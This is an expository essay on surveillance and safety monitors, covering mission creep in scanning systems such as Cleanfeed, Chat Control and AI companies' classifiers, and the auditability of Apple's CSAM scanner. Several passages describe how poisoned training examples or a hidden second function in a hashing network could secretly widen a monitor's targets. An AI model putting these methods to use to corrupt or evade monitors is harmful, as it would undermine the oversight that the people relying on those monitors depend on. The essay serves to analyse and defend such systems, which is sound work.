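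Several servers must cooperate to make a comparison, because each holds only part of the key. A thief who stole only the encrypted list would learn very little, but one who also had enough of the key could test guesses and find out which sequences were on the list. SecureDNA looks for exact matches to short stretches of DNA and to predicted variants, so it can use cryptographic functions that don't reveal roughly what the original was. A DNA company still can't read the entries, and has to trust the biologists who choose them, much as Apple would have had to trust NCMEC.

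Biologists have also found a way to give outside researchers access. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that existing screening software often missed them. The team deposited the sensitive data with IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, instead of publishing them. IBBIS reviews researchers' requests and grants different levels of access depending on the risk. It could still make poor decisions about whom to admit, but researchers can at least apply.

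The rule of two jurisdictions would suit DNA screening fairly well, because two lists of sequences can be compared entry by entry. A trained classifier has no entries to compare, so the rule can't be applied to it directly. Corruption is also harder to find in a classifier. Abelson and colleagues warn that someone who supplies specially prepared training examples could make a classifier react to a hidden target as well as the intended one, and that inspecting the examples might not reveal it.

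A developer could instead train two classifiers on material from different custodians and act only when both flag a request. This would protect users from one corrupt custodian, but either custodian could then let dangerous requests through by leaving relevant material out of its set. For nuclear weapons, there are few candidates for a second custodian. Britain has the expertise, but it has exchanged weapons information with the United States under a treaty since 1958, so its indicators would hardly be independent.

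## Mission creep: how a monitor's purpose widens

A monitor's purpose can widen beyond what people accepted, even if its custodians are honest and its matches are correct. This mission creep can happen in four ways.

| Route | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More targets | The operator looks for more things with the same technique | A blocklist of abuse images gains a piracy site |
| More kinds of content | The monitor moves to material that needs a new technique | Known images, then new images, then text |
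| More places, or compulsion | The monitor runs somewhere new, or becomes mandatory | From a company's servers to everyone's phones |
| New uses | Other people get the results or records, or use them for something else | Stored chats become evidence in a lawsuit |

A monitor's purpose can widen without mission creep. If a legislature proposes a new target, debates it in public and votes, it has extended the monitor openly, and people who dislike the result had a chance to oppose it. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask whether the people affected heard about the change before it happened, and whether somebody had to justify the new purpose on its own merits or only had to point out that the tool already existed.

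The distinction is not always clear, because a series of open extensions can add up to a system that voters would have rejected if anyone had proposed it all at once. It also leaves out deception. China's Green Dam software, which the government advertised in 2009 as a pornography filter, also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong". Because that function was hidden in the software from the beginning, it is a problem of auditability rather than creep.

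### The argument in four premises

"Once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them," write Abelson and colleagues. Their case against client-side scanning rests on four premises:

1. Once the scanner is installed, the capability to search people's devices exists.
2. Extending the search to other material is cheap.
3. Somebody with power or money will want to extend it.
4. Only policy stands in the way.

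They conclude that the scanner's scope will probably widen. The premises can't show that it must, but repeated proposals make it more likely. If somebody proposes an extension once a year and each proposal has a one-in-ten chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds within a decade is about 65%. Opponents have to defeat every proposal, unless they can also get an extension repealed.

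Abelson and colleagues suggested that courts might first require scanners to block intimate images shared without consent, and that copyright owners might then sue to have their own material blocked. In Britain, copyright owners had already used the courts to get material blocked ten years before the first version of the paper appeared.

### The film studios and the abuse-image filter

In 2004 BT, Britain's largest internet provider, introduced a filter called Cleanfeed to block web pages on the IWF's list. The filter diverted traffic to suspect internet addresses and then checked which page the customer had asked for.

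Newzbin was a members' site that helped people find pirated films. The High Court held its operator liable for copyright infringement in 2010, and the company collapsed. A nearly identical site called Newzbin2 soon appeared abroad, and six Hollywood studios asked the court to make BT block it using Cleanfeed. Mr Justice Arnold agreed on 28 July 2011 in *Twentieth Century Fox v British Telecommunications*.

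The studios relied on section 97A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, which lets a court issue an injunction against an internet provider that knows somebody is using its service to infringe copyright. The government had added that section in 2003, a year before Cleanfeed, so the legal power to block websites already existed, and the filter made it easy to use. The judge observed that BT would only have to apply a technique it already used for another purpose. When he settled the details that October, BT's estimated cost was about £5,000 initially and £100 for each later update.

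Other claimants then won court orders requiring British internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, websites selling counterfeit luxury goods in 2014, and servers streaming Premier League football in 2017. In 2022, sanctions regulations required providers to take reasonable steps to block the websites of Russian state broadcasters.

Newzbin2 seems to be a lawful and rather mild case of mission creep. The studios had to argue their case in open court under an existing statute, and the judge published his reasons. But part of the justification was that BT already had the filter, which its customers had accepted as a defence against child abuse images, not as an aid to the film industry. Cleanfeed ran on BT's network rather than on anyone's computer, and it blocked pages without reporting the people who asked for them. A scanner that reports matches could do more harm if its purpose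 widened in the same way.

### Is the extension really cheap?

Courts consider how much work an order involves, so having already built a scanner can make it harder for a company to resist an order to use it. In Newzbin2, Cleanfeed's existence counted against BT for this reason. In 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking a dead attacker's iPhone, Apple objected that it would have to create software that did not exist. The FBI got in another way and dropped the case, so no appeal court ruled on that objection, but a company that had already installed a scanner could not raise it. Newzbin2 therefore helps to answer an objection to the first premise, which is that an existing scanner adds little danger because Apple can already send any software it likes to an iPhone, and a government could demand a scanner even if Apple had not built one.

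The second premise holds for scanners that match images against a list, but much less for scanners that interpret language. An operator needs only another hash to search for another known image, whereas searching for grooming requires a classifier that can judge conversations. In 2022, two technical directors at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, suggested running such language models on people's phones.

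Anderson (2022), a Cambridge security engineer who also co-wrote *Bugs in our pockets*, replied in *Chat Control or Child Protection?* that classifiers working from text alone seldom got their error rates much below 5–10%. He put the EU's traffic at ten billion messages a day, so even an error rate of 0.001% would produce 100,000 false alarms daily. Britain's National Crime Agency needed 200 staff to sort through about 100,000 reports a year. At that rate, handling the false alarms would take 73,000 people.

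The European Commission seems to have underestimated how many false alarms scanning would produce. According to Anderson, an internal paper assumed a 10% false positive rate but applied it only to a million true detections, which gives 100,000 false alarms. Applied to all ten billion daily messages, the same rate gives a billion false alarms a day, or 625 for every police officer in Europe.

New targets may also require new organizations to collect examples of them. Anderson asked who would assemble the examples for a classifier of terrorist recruitment, since NCMEC collects only material about children.

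The expense of judging text was therefore a real barrier in 2022, but better AI is lowering it. Anthropic's newer classifier has a refusal rate of 0.05%, a hundredth of the lower end of Anderson's range, although it does a different task and the rate is still 50 times too high for his 0.001%. A safeguard that depends on poor technology weakens as the technology improves, so anyone who relied on this one in 2022 should be less comfortable now.

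### Who wants more

Plenty of evidence supports the third premise. Anderson cites a leaked 2020 EU paper showing that the search for illegal images of children would be the first argument for scanning encrypted messages, while the internal discussion also touched on terrorism. Abelson and colleagues expected pressure to add face recognition because NCMEC also looks for missing children.

Europol, the EU's police agency, appears to have wanted new uses for scanning as well as new targets. In September 2023 the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network published an account of a July 2022 meeting between Europol and Commission officials. According to the minutes, Europol wanted the police to receive everything scanning produced, without a new EU centre filtering it first, because even an innocent image might someday be useful. Its officials also suggested that detection could help with other kinds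 of crime.

Nobody has granted the wish recorded in the meeting minutes, but the minutes make it hard to dismiss the critics' worry as imaginary. The Commission's proposal of May 2022 covered new images and grooming as well as known images, but this was an open extension, set out in the published text. The temporary law of 2021 had already allowed companies to look for all three voluntarily, so the bigger change in the proposal was compulsion.

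### What Apple withdrew and what it kept

The fourth premise groups very different things under the word "policy". A company's promise, an act of parliament and a constitutional right are all policy in the sense that none of them is cryptography, but some are harder to change than others.

Apple promised to refuse government demands to scan for other targets, but it withdrew the photo scanner before any government made such a demand. In August 2023 its director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, explained the decision in a letter to a child-safety group that wanted the plan revived. Apple now argued, almost exactly as its critics had in 2021, that scanning for one type of content would make bulk surveillance possible and create a desire to search other messaging systems.

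Apple's withdrawal shows that public opposition can stop a scanner before launch, but it is poor evidence about whether a scanner in daily use would stay narrow. Apple's nudity warning for children is a better test because Apple released it, in December 2021. In 2023 the company extended it from still images to video and from Messages to AirDrop and other features, and turned it on by default for children under 13. In 2025 it announced that it would extend the warning to FaceTime video calls.

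So a real client-side scanner widened within a few years, by two of the four routes. Its use of the results narrowed, however, because Apple dropped the notifications to parents before release. Apple also announced each change.

In December 2025, the British government said in its strategy on violence against women and girls that it wanted to make it impossible for children in the UK to take, share or view nude images, and that it would work with technology companies on detecting nudity on devices. Press reports described a plan to encourage Apple and Google to block such images by default, with adults proving their age to remove the block. The government began with a request rather than an order. But a default block would turn a tool that families choose to use into a condition of using the phone for anyone who hadn't passed an age check.

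Under Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can order searches of private messages for CSAM, but it can order searches for terrorist content only in public posts. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that some services should also use hash matching for terrorist material and for intimate images shared without consent. Abelson and colleagues had predicted this extension, although it came from a regulator's public consultation instead of a court, and many people would welcome it. The Act doesn't allow Ofcom's codes of practice to recommend such technology for private messages.

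### The European vote that was lost and won

The EU's temporary law is the best evidence on how much a legislature can restrain a monitor. It applied to services such as messaging, webmail and internet telephony, as Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires* explains. It was due to expire in August 2024, but lawmakers extended it to 3 April 2026. The Commission asked for two more years.

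Parliament wanted a shorter and narrower extension. Under its position in the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, the law would run only until 3 August 2027, and companies would look for new images and grooming only in targeted cases, after a specific report from a user, a trusted organisation or an authority. The Council supported the Commission's text without changes. Talks collapsed on 16 March 2026. In Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy directive derogation fail* (2026), a spokesperson for the Cypriot presidency of the Council blamed members of Parliament for insisting on changing the scope.

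On 26 March the European Parliament rejected the extension outright, by 311 votes to 228. According to an opponent whom Tsai quotes, members had first voted down the automated assessment of unknown material by a single vote. The law lapsed on 3 April.

Stan (2026), in *EU Parliament revives child-abuse scanning bill*, reports that the centre-right European People's Party pushed to revive the law and governments restarted the process. On 9 July, 314 members voted against the law, 276 voted for it and 17 abstained. At this second reading, opponents needed 361 votes, a majority of all the seats in Parliament, to reject it, so the more than one hundred members who didn't vote helped the law as much as if they had voted for it.

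Breyer (2026), in *EU Parliament greenlights Chat Control 1.0*, describes a vote that most reports left out. Members voted 322 to 255 in favor of limiting the scanning of private communications to suspects identified by the judiciary. The 322 votes also fell short of the 361 needed. Breyer, a former member of Parliament, is one of the law's fiercest opponents, but the vote counts are a matter of record.

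An amendment exempting end-to-end encrypted communications passed, and the Council accepted the amended text on 23 July. Scanning remains voluntary for companies until 3 April 2028. The original temporary law had no such exemption, so a company that wants to put a scanner into an encrypted messaging app can no longer rely on this law for permission. Breyer calls the exemption symbolic because companies weren't scanning encrypted messages anyway. He is right about current practice, but he understates the change in what the law permits.

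By the definition above, the 2026 law is not mission creep. It added no targets or uses, it covers fewer places than before, and lawmakers debated it in public. Child-safety organisations had asked for it, calling the end of the scheme irresponsible, according to B.T.'s *EU forlænger ordning med scanning af beskeder for overgrebsmateriale* (2026). But the scheme's duration has grown, and an exception meant to last three years will have been available for nearly seven, with a gap of less than four months. The July vote illustrates why critics say opponents must win every time. Opponents won in March but lost in July, even though they again had more votes than the supporters.

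### The talks on a permanent law

The permanent law could still widen scanning by all four routes. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that a sixth round of negotiations, on 29 September, failed to settle the question of private chats. The Council could not accept Parliament's model of orders against specific suspects because its own members disagreed. According to the Council's note, as summarised by Alexandersson (2026) in *Chat Control 2*, some governments opposed orders aimed at particular users, while others opposed orders that would lead to indiscriminate scanning. Some might accept limits such as advance search plans and later reviews, but the presidency insisted that the rules must not hinder or delay voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages.

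In November, the Council was apparently considering going around Parliament's negotiating team, Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, the Irish presidency wanted to involve the leaders of the political groups, hoping they would be less "hardline", but denied having contacted them. France presented the exclusion of encrypted content as a concession governments had already made. France and Hungary both said they would not give up the detection of grooming.

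Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists asked the EU on 1 December to abandon indiscriminate scanning, the day before the governments' ambassadors met to discuss a new mandate. The deal then under discussion would combine what each side wanted by letting voluntary scanning continue and also giving authorities broader detection orders than Parliament had proposed. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German civil-liberties group, told Reuter that this was ridiculous, because having both mass surveillance and targeted measures is no compromise when the question is which to have.

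In these talks, "voluntary" describes the position of the company, not that of the customer whose messages it scans. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, said that mass surveillance without suspicion doesn't become lawful just because providers may choose it. Companies may not be entirely free to choose either. A critic quoted by Tsai says that the Council's 2025 text would reward or penalise services according to whether they scan, which would make scanning a business expectation. If that is right, scanning could become practically compulsory without any legislator voting to require it.

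If the negotiators fail on 8 December, the temporary law stays in force until April 2028. The critics' fourth premise is true but less alarming than it sounds, because policy alone prevented compulsory scanning in Europe for four and a half years.

### From moderating chats to calling the police

AI companies can widen their monitoring without installing anything on a phone. They can add targets, infer new things from the same text, or find new uses for what they have stored.

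In August 2025, OpenAI described one new use for its monitoring in a blog post mainly about users in emotional distress. If its systems detected someone planning to hurt other people, a small team would review the conversation and might tell the police if it found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

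This rule had already failed to catch a serious case. In June 2025 OpenAI flagged and closed the account of a person who went on to carry out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Employees discussed whether to alert the police, but the company decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan. It contacted the police only after the shooting. When this became public, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa and said they were considering all options, including legislation.

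OpenAI then loosened its criteria. It told the Canadian government that it might now refer a user who had not named a target, method or time, and that it would have reported the account under the new rules. It also promised a direct line of contact with the Canadian police.

Both steps widened the use of the results, and OpenAI announced both with reasons. They look more like open extensions than creep, with two reservations. First, no legislature set the threshold. OpenAI decided by itself when a private conversation should reach the police, then changed its mind under pressure from one government. Second, the change came after a terrible case in which a referral might have saved lives. Such cases make the danger of too high a threshold clear, but nobody hears about the people a lower one would wrongly expose, such as a novelist, or a teenager with a violent fantasy and no intention of acting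 on it.

OpenAI had good reason to change the rule, because a company that has read a credible threat can't easily justify keeping quiet about it. But a referral rule written for imminent violence could later cover drug offences or immigration with little change to the monitoring system. Preventing that requires restricting referrals, because the monitoring is already in place.

### Deleted chats and a copyright lawsuit

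On 13 May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The *New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be especially likely to delete their conversations, which would destroy evidence.

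OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The order required it to keep them indefinitely, including those of people who had nothing to do with the case. One user tried to intervene, arguing that the order amounted to mass surveillance, but the judge rejected that argument. OpenAI appealed unsuccessfully to the district judge. Its duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after more than four months. In November Judge Wang ordered the company to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

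This is the clearest case of creep among the AI examples. People had deleted their chats on the understanding that they would disappear, with no advance notice that a dispute over newspaper articles would change that. As in Newzbin2, the creep was lawful and copyright owners asked for it. OpenAI fought the new use. A trustworthy operator is therefore not enough to prevent creep, because a court can make the operator break its promise.

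The judge had a reason for the order, since courts routinely require companies to preserve evidence and a defendant who could delete it on schedule would have an obvious advantage. OpenAI kept the deleted chats separately and let only a small legal and security team access them. The order did not require OpenAI to give them to the publishers.

### Classifiers for more fields

When Anthropic introduced its constitutional classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said they were narrowly aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In April 2026 it released Claude Opus 4.7 with safeguards that block high-risk cybersecurity requests, and set up a programme through which security professionals could apply for access. OpenAI likewise applied its strictest safeguards first to biology, in July 2025, and then to cybersecurity, in February 2026.

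Extending the classifiers to cybersecurity gave them new targets, but it was hardly mission creep. The companies had already named cybersecurity as a risk in their published frameworks, and they announced the extensions when they judged their models capable enough to be dangerous. The new field needed its own justification, but that still came from the companies, which also decide how many legitimate requests the classifiers may block.

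Age prediction is a less comfortable example because it classifies the person writing, while a weapons classifier looks only at the subject of a message. In September 2025 OpenAI announced a system to estimate whether a ChatGPT user was under 18, giving child safety as the reason, and in January 2026 it began introducing the system widely. An adult mistaken for a teenager can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. A company that can infer a user's age from behaviour could try to infer their health or politics with much the same methods.

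The critics' second premise holds more strongly for AI monitors than for Apple's scanner. Anthropic generates training examples for its classifiers from a written set of rules, so it can cover a new danger by changing the rules and training again. An operator who uses a general language model as a monitor may only have to edit a sentence in its instructions. This flexibility helps when a new kind of attack appears, but it also means someone could give a monitor a new target in an afternoon, without a new custodian or a new collection of dangerous material.

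### Limits that can bind

A company's statement of purpose is the weakest limit, since the company can rewrite it and a court can override it. A law is harder to change, but it needs to specify what is forbidden as well as what is allowed. The IWF's list had a clear purpose, but the studios could still use the filter behind it because another statute allowed them to. The EU's temporary law sets a firmer limit because it explicitly excludes encrypted messages from the scanning it permits.

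Expiry dates help less than one might hope, as the repeated extensions show, but they force governments to decide again whether to renew the law. The next decision should at least be better informed. According to Alexandersson (2026), in *Chat Control 2*, companies that scan under the temporary law must publish figures on matches and errors, including false positives, from 1 February 2027, and the Commission must evaluate the law in February 2028, two months before it expires.

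A narrow design can make a monitor hard to extend even when the law would permit it. Abelson and colleagues cite a speed camera that detects only speeding vehicles at one location, and wiretapping equipment that supports only a limited number of wiretaps at once. An official who wants to tap everyone's phone has to buy new equipment, which takes money and attracts attention. For an AI service, the equivalent might be a small classifier that recognises only weapons questions and can only withhold an answer. It would be deliberately less adaptable than a general model with access to the whole account. Handling threats of violence would require a separate system, with its own justification and its own rules about the police.

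Short retention is the hardest limit for a later decision to undo, because a company can't hand over records it has already deleted, even if a court orders it to start keeping new ones. The order against OpenAI overrode the 30-day deletion rule, for example, but it did not affect business customers whose contracts required OpenAI to store nothing.

Safety monitoring gives companies a reason to keep chats, since catching an attack prepared over many chats requires a record of them. Companies also tend to keep the chats they find suspicious the longest. Anthropic's privacy terms in 2025 allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. Deleting the text early and keeping only the score would protect a user's privacy in most respects, but a user whom the classifier had wrongly flagged would have a bad score on file and no conversation to disprove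 it.

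## Auditability: what outsiders can check

Limits on a monitor's purpose mean little if nobody outside can tell whether the operator keeps to them. Auditability involves three questions:

1. Software: does the program do what the operator claims, and nothing else?
2. List: do the targets include only what the operator claims?
3. Use: has anybody used the system or its results for another purpose?

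Answering one question can leave the others open. Researchers found Green Dam's political keywords in 2009 because the filter ran on ordinary PCs, where they could take it apart. That answered the questions about the software and the list, but the researchers couldn't tell from the program what Chinese officials did with its reports. CSAM scanners are harder to check than Green Dam, because their operators have good reasons to keep the list secret even from honest researchers.

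### What Apple offered

In its security review, Apple wrote that users should not have to trust Apple, any other single organisation, or even a group of colluding organisations under one government. It made three offers to support this goal.

Apple distributes a single signed operating system image worldwide. The hash list, NeuralHash and the match threshold would all have been part of it, so Apple could not have given one suspect a special list without giving it to every customer. Researchers could also have examined this software. Five times in the review, Apple describes a claim about the photo scanner as "subject to code inspection by security researchers".

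Apple also promised to publish a root hash of the encrypted list for each version of the operating system. The term comes from Merkle trees, which hash the entries of a list, then hash those hashes in pairs, and repeat until one root hash remains. These are cryptographic hashes, so replacing one entry changes the root completely. Customers could have looked up the root hash in their phone's settings and compared it with the published one. A Merkle tree also allows a short proof that an entry belongs to a list, which takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, for a list of a million entries.

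The third offer was an audit. Each custodian would have given the auditor a statement identifying the full list it had sent to Apple, without revealing any hashes. Apple would then have proved, in a secure room on its premises, that it had correctly computed the overlap between the custodians' lists and encrypted the result. A custodian could have carried out the audit itself. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) mentions a memo in which Apple promised an independent auditor, but Apple set no date for publishing the root hashes.

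If the audit succeeded and a phone held a list with the published root hash, that list contained exactly the entries that custodians in two jurisdictions had submitted, so a rogue Apple employee could not have added a photo of a protest. This guarantee is valuable, and companies that scan on their own servers offer their customers nothing like it.

Apple's first description of the system did not provide even this. In *The Broken Promise of Apple's Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System*, Canetti and Kaptchuk (2021) pointed out that NCMEC itself could not have checked the list. Apple stored the entries in a table and filled the empty slots with random values. An auditor could not have distinguished a random value from the encoded hash of an extra image. Canetti and Kaptchuk thought Apple could fix this fairly easily. Three days later, possibly in response, Apple offered to prove that the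 encryption was correct. But it never specified the details of the audit, as Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk note in *Analyzing Cryptography in Context* (2026).

### What a matching root hash leaves open

In Educated Guesswork, Rescorla accepted Apple's general reasoning but doubted that it provided much assurance in practice. One problem is that the phone reports its own root hash, so a phone that has been tampered with can display the correct hash while using a different list. To rule this out, a researcher would have to examine that particular phone without relying on any of its software. Even reading the storage directly might not be enough, because the storage has its own processor that could also be compromised.

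An identical list also doesn't guarantee identical treatment. Apple could have put every country's targets into one worldwide list and sorted the matches on its servers, for instance by using a different second list for each country. Every phone would still have shown the same root hash. The scanner could also have read different parts of the list depending on where the phone was, though researchers might have noticed that in the code.

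Inspecting the code is also difficult. Most of the iPhone's software is not open source, and Apple had not published the details of NeuralHash. In 2019 it sued Corellium, which sold virtual iPhones to security researchers. Rescorla considered it "a bit of a category error" to call the scanner independently verifiable when customers have to trust Apple with the rest of the phone anyway. That is a fair point about Apple, but people who buy an iPhone have not chosen to trust the custodians or the governments that might pressure those custodians.

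### Why no proof can show that an image is illegal

Apple's audit would have proved a statement about lists of numbers. It could not have proved that every image behind those numbers is illegal, because that depends on what the images show and on the law. Canetti and Kaptchuk explain that nobody can define CSAM as an algorithm, so a cryptographic proof has nothing to check an image against. Even the IWF's analysts, who examined the picture itself, had trouble deciding what to do about the cover of *Virgin Killer*.

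Canetti and Kaptchuk proposed partial substitutes that use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Apple could have used such a proof to show everyone that it had used the custodians' list, without anyone having to visit its premises. Phones could have been set to take part in scanning only if the proof was valid.

To increase trust in the list, NCMEC could have proved that Apple's classifier for sexually explicit pictures would flag every image on it. This would have made it difficult to add a photo of a protest, but would not have kept out legal pornography. It would also have depended on a classifier whose accuracy nobody outside Apple knew. Alternatively, every police force, court and company that handled an image could have signed it digitally. NCMEC could then have proved that all the images had the required signatures and published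 statistics on where the images came from.

Neither substitute would stop the dishonest supplier that Hooda and colleagues imagined. The doctored images in their scenario look like real illegal material, so the classifier would flag them. If the supplier is a police force, its signatures would be valid too.

### Letting the public check

Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed three practical checks that work with existing systems of this kind.

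The first lets outside groups certify the list. A group approves the entries once it is satisfied with them, and the public can verify that the approved list is the one in use. People who distrust Apple and NCMEC might trust a children's charity or a civil-liberties organisation, but someone in that group still has to find out what the images show.

The second check lets the operator prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list. Suppose people fear that a government has added a famous photo of the Tiananmen Square protests. The operator can publish a proof that the photo's hash is absent, without disclosing the listed hashes. This only works for pictures somebody thinks to ask about, and a heavily cropped copy might have a different hash and need its own proof.

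The third check eventually notifies users if the company saw their innocent photos because of a false match. Without such a rule, people depend on the company or the police to tell them. The San Francisco father whom Google reported waited about ten months to learn of the investigation. Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't fully resolve whether to trust the list or the software.

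Google researchers took a different approach. Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues (2023), in *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting*, designed a system that identifies who is responsible for each entry:

1. Each custodian signs the entries it submits.
2. The operator selects entries, for example those that enough custodians have signed, and sends them to phones in encrypted form with the signatures.
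3. The operator records each version of the list in a log that it can add to but can't rewrite. Phones check that their list is in the log.
4. When a file matches an entry, the phone can decrypt the signatures for that entry. If there are too few, it ignores the match.
5. A user who disagrees can show the evidence to anyone, such as a journalist or a judge. A few privileged auditors can also see the whole list and the original material.

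Thomas and colleagues assume a custodian might cheat if it expected not to be caught. A government could still force a custodian to list a protest photo, but the entry would carry the custodian's signature, and the first person whose phone blocked the photo could prove what had happened. The log needs independent witnesses because a dishonest operator might otherwise show different logs to different people. Web browsers already use similar public logs to catch fraudulent website certificates.

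This openness has drawbacks. The system warns the user or blocks the file, and never reports anyone, so the user learns about every match. That works well for a link to a fake bank, but a collector of abuse images could use it to find out which files the authorities know about. The system also uses SHA-256 to avoid false matches, so changing a single pixel lets an image escape detection. Apple had hidden the result from the phone and used a perceptual hash to avoid these weaknesses. Appealing is also awkward because the user has to admit to having the file.

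| Measure | Software | List | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signed system image | Researchers can inspect it, with difficulty | Makes it hard to target one person with a special list | No answer |
| Root hash and audit | No answer | Shows that the entries came from the custodians | No answer |
| Certification by outside groups | No answer | Shows who else approves the entries | No answer |
| Proof of absence | No answer | Rules out particular pictures | No answer |
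| Notice of false matches | May reveal errors | May reveal bad entries | Tells people when the company has seen an innocent photo |
| Signed entries in a public log | Helps if the operator also logs the program | Shows who listed a matching file | Gives users evidence for an appeal |

### Auditors who may look at the images

Someone eventually has to look at the images to answer the list question, so Abelson and colleagues want a legal safe haven for adversarial auditors. They also want these auditors to see the training data behind classifiers. Users, they argue, should eventually learn what the scanner examined, what it flagged and what the authorities received. This disclosure would help with the use question.

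Some supporters of scanning want nearly the same thing. Levy and Robinson, the two GCHQ technical directors, proposed in *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) that custodians publish a root hash and that searches fail if the list doesn't match it. A third party would then audit the images. They thought the legal barriers to such an audit would be fairly easy to overcome.

The two sides differ more on what an audit could achieve. Levy and Robinson think it could assure the public that the list contains only abuse images. Abelson and colleagues reply that even in a meaningful audit, auditors have to trust that the material is what it appears to be, so they can't test every way the system might fail.

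At least one such audit has been done. NCMEC hired Concentrix, a business-services company, to review one of its hash lists, and reported that 99.99% of the images and videos reviewed were CSAM under American federal law. This is better evidence about the list than any root hash could provide. At that rate, a list of a million entries would contain about 100 that did not belong there. But NCMEC chose the auditor, and a doctored image that really showed abuse would have passed.

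Auditors also need to be adversarial, because a random sample is a good way to estimate how careless a custodian is but a poor way to find a few planted entries. Suppose a government has planted 100 harmless images in a list of a million. An auditor who looks at 1,000 entries at random has only about a 10% chance of finding even one of them. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to look at nearly 30,000, almost all of which show children being abused. An auditor trying to catch a government would do better to start with recent additions from a single police force.

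### A function that tests don't reveal

Code inspection works best on code that a person can read. The behavior of a neural network such as NeuralHash depends largely on numbers learned in training, often millions of them. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) investigated whether a supplier could hide a second function in a hashing network.

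Researchers trained a network to recognise one chosen person's face without making it worse at detecting copies of known images. It identified that person 67% of the time in photos it had not seen. The supplier could activate this hidden function by adding a single image to the list of known images, and that image looked like ordinary illegal material.

An auditor would probably approve both the network and the list. The network would perform normally in tests of copy detection. If the auditor suspected face recognition and tried photos of other people, the network would not recognise them, because it was not a general face-recognition system. To find the face recognition, the auditor would have to test the network with photos of the right person, without knowing who that was.

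The attack requires a supplier who provides the network, sets how close a match must be, adds an image to the list and can see the flagged photos. Apple's plan would have been hard to attack this way, since Apple developed its own network, required exact matches and did not intend to show anyone a photo until an account had 30 matches. But a government might choose the supplier. Under the European Commission's 2022 proposal, a new EU centre would have offered detection technology to companies, and Ofcom can require a British service to use technology it has accredited.

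Nobody has reported such a function in a real scanner. Still, the study shows that researchers can have the complete software, run it as often as they like and still be unable to answer the software question. Publishing the training data and method might help, because others could then train the network themselves and compare the results. That would be possible for a perceptual hash, which can learn from ordinary pictures, but not for a classifier trained on abuse images.

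### Why sound proofs missed the objections

Cryptographers had checked Apple's proofs before the announcement, and few critics later questioned the proofs. Canetti and colleagues argue that Apple followed the field's best practice of analysing the cryptographic protocol separately from the people and programs around it. Most public objections concerned those people and programs.

The three researchers developed a method for describing the whole system in layers. The innermost layer is what the cryptography guarantees, for example that Apple can't open any vouchers until an account reaches the threshold. The next layer is ordinary software that should behave as intended but that no proof covers. The outermost layer is human decisions for which no program can define a right answer. The analyst also traces every piece of data back to the person or program that supplied it.

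Tracing the hash list back in this way leads to an administrator at NCMEC. In the original design, that administrator's judgement is the only protection against a harmless image being added to the list, which was the critics' objection about new targets. The hashes then pass through Apple's software, which could change them before the protocol begins, as critics worried about rogue insiders had said. The phone's software chooses which hash to submit with each photo, so a modified phone could submit a false one and evade the scanner.

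The method also exposes vague promises. Apple had said it would learn nothing about images that did not match the known CSAM database. Canetti and colleagues suggest a more accurate version, in which Apple learns nothing about images whose perceptual hashes differ from those of the images it selected for scanning. This version is much less reassuring because it doesn't guarantee that the selected images are CSAM.

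Rediscovering known objections is weak evidence for a method, because the researchers knew what to look for. But they also found a privacy leak that, as far as they know, nobody had discussed publicly. Apple saves storage space by deriving a photo's encryption key from the photo itself, a technique called convergent encryption. Two people who store exactly the same file therefore produce identical encrypted files, so Apple can tell that they match.

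Suppose one person sends another an abuse image and both back it up. When the recipient's account reaches 30 matches, Apple can open that person's copy. It can then see that the sender has the same file, even if it is the sender's only match, which the threshold was supposed to prevent. Canetti and colleagues, who note that they are not lawyers, think Apple would probably have had to report everyone who stored the file, which could include people who received it without asking for it. The leak affects only exact copies, and it matters only for customers whose photos Apple can't already read. In 2021 there were few if any such customers.

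Their method has a large gap of its own. It treats the perceptual hash as a black box with no guaranteed properties, so it gives no information about how often NeuralHash makes mistakes. It also can't guarantee that the analyst has thought of every threat.

### Checking an AI company's monitor

Most AI safety monitors are harder for outsiders to check than Apple's scanner was, because they run on the company's servers and nobody else has a copy to reverse-engineer.

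*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (2026) proposes a way to give customers some control. The AI company and the customer both sign a plan that states what the monitor may look for, and changing the plan requires new signatures from both. An open-source language model applies the plan inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs there. The monitor never evaluates questions outside the plan. The hardware provides signed evidence, called an attestation, of which program is running.

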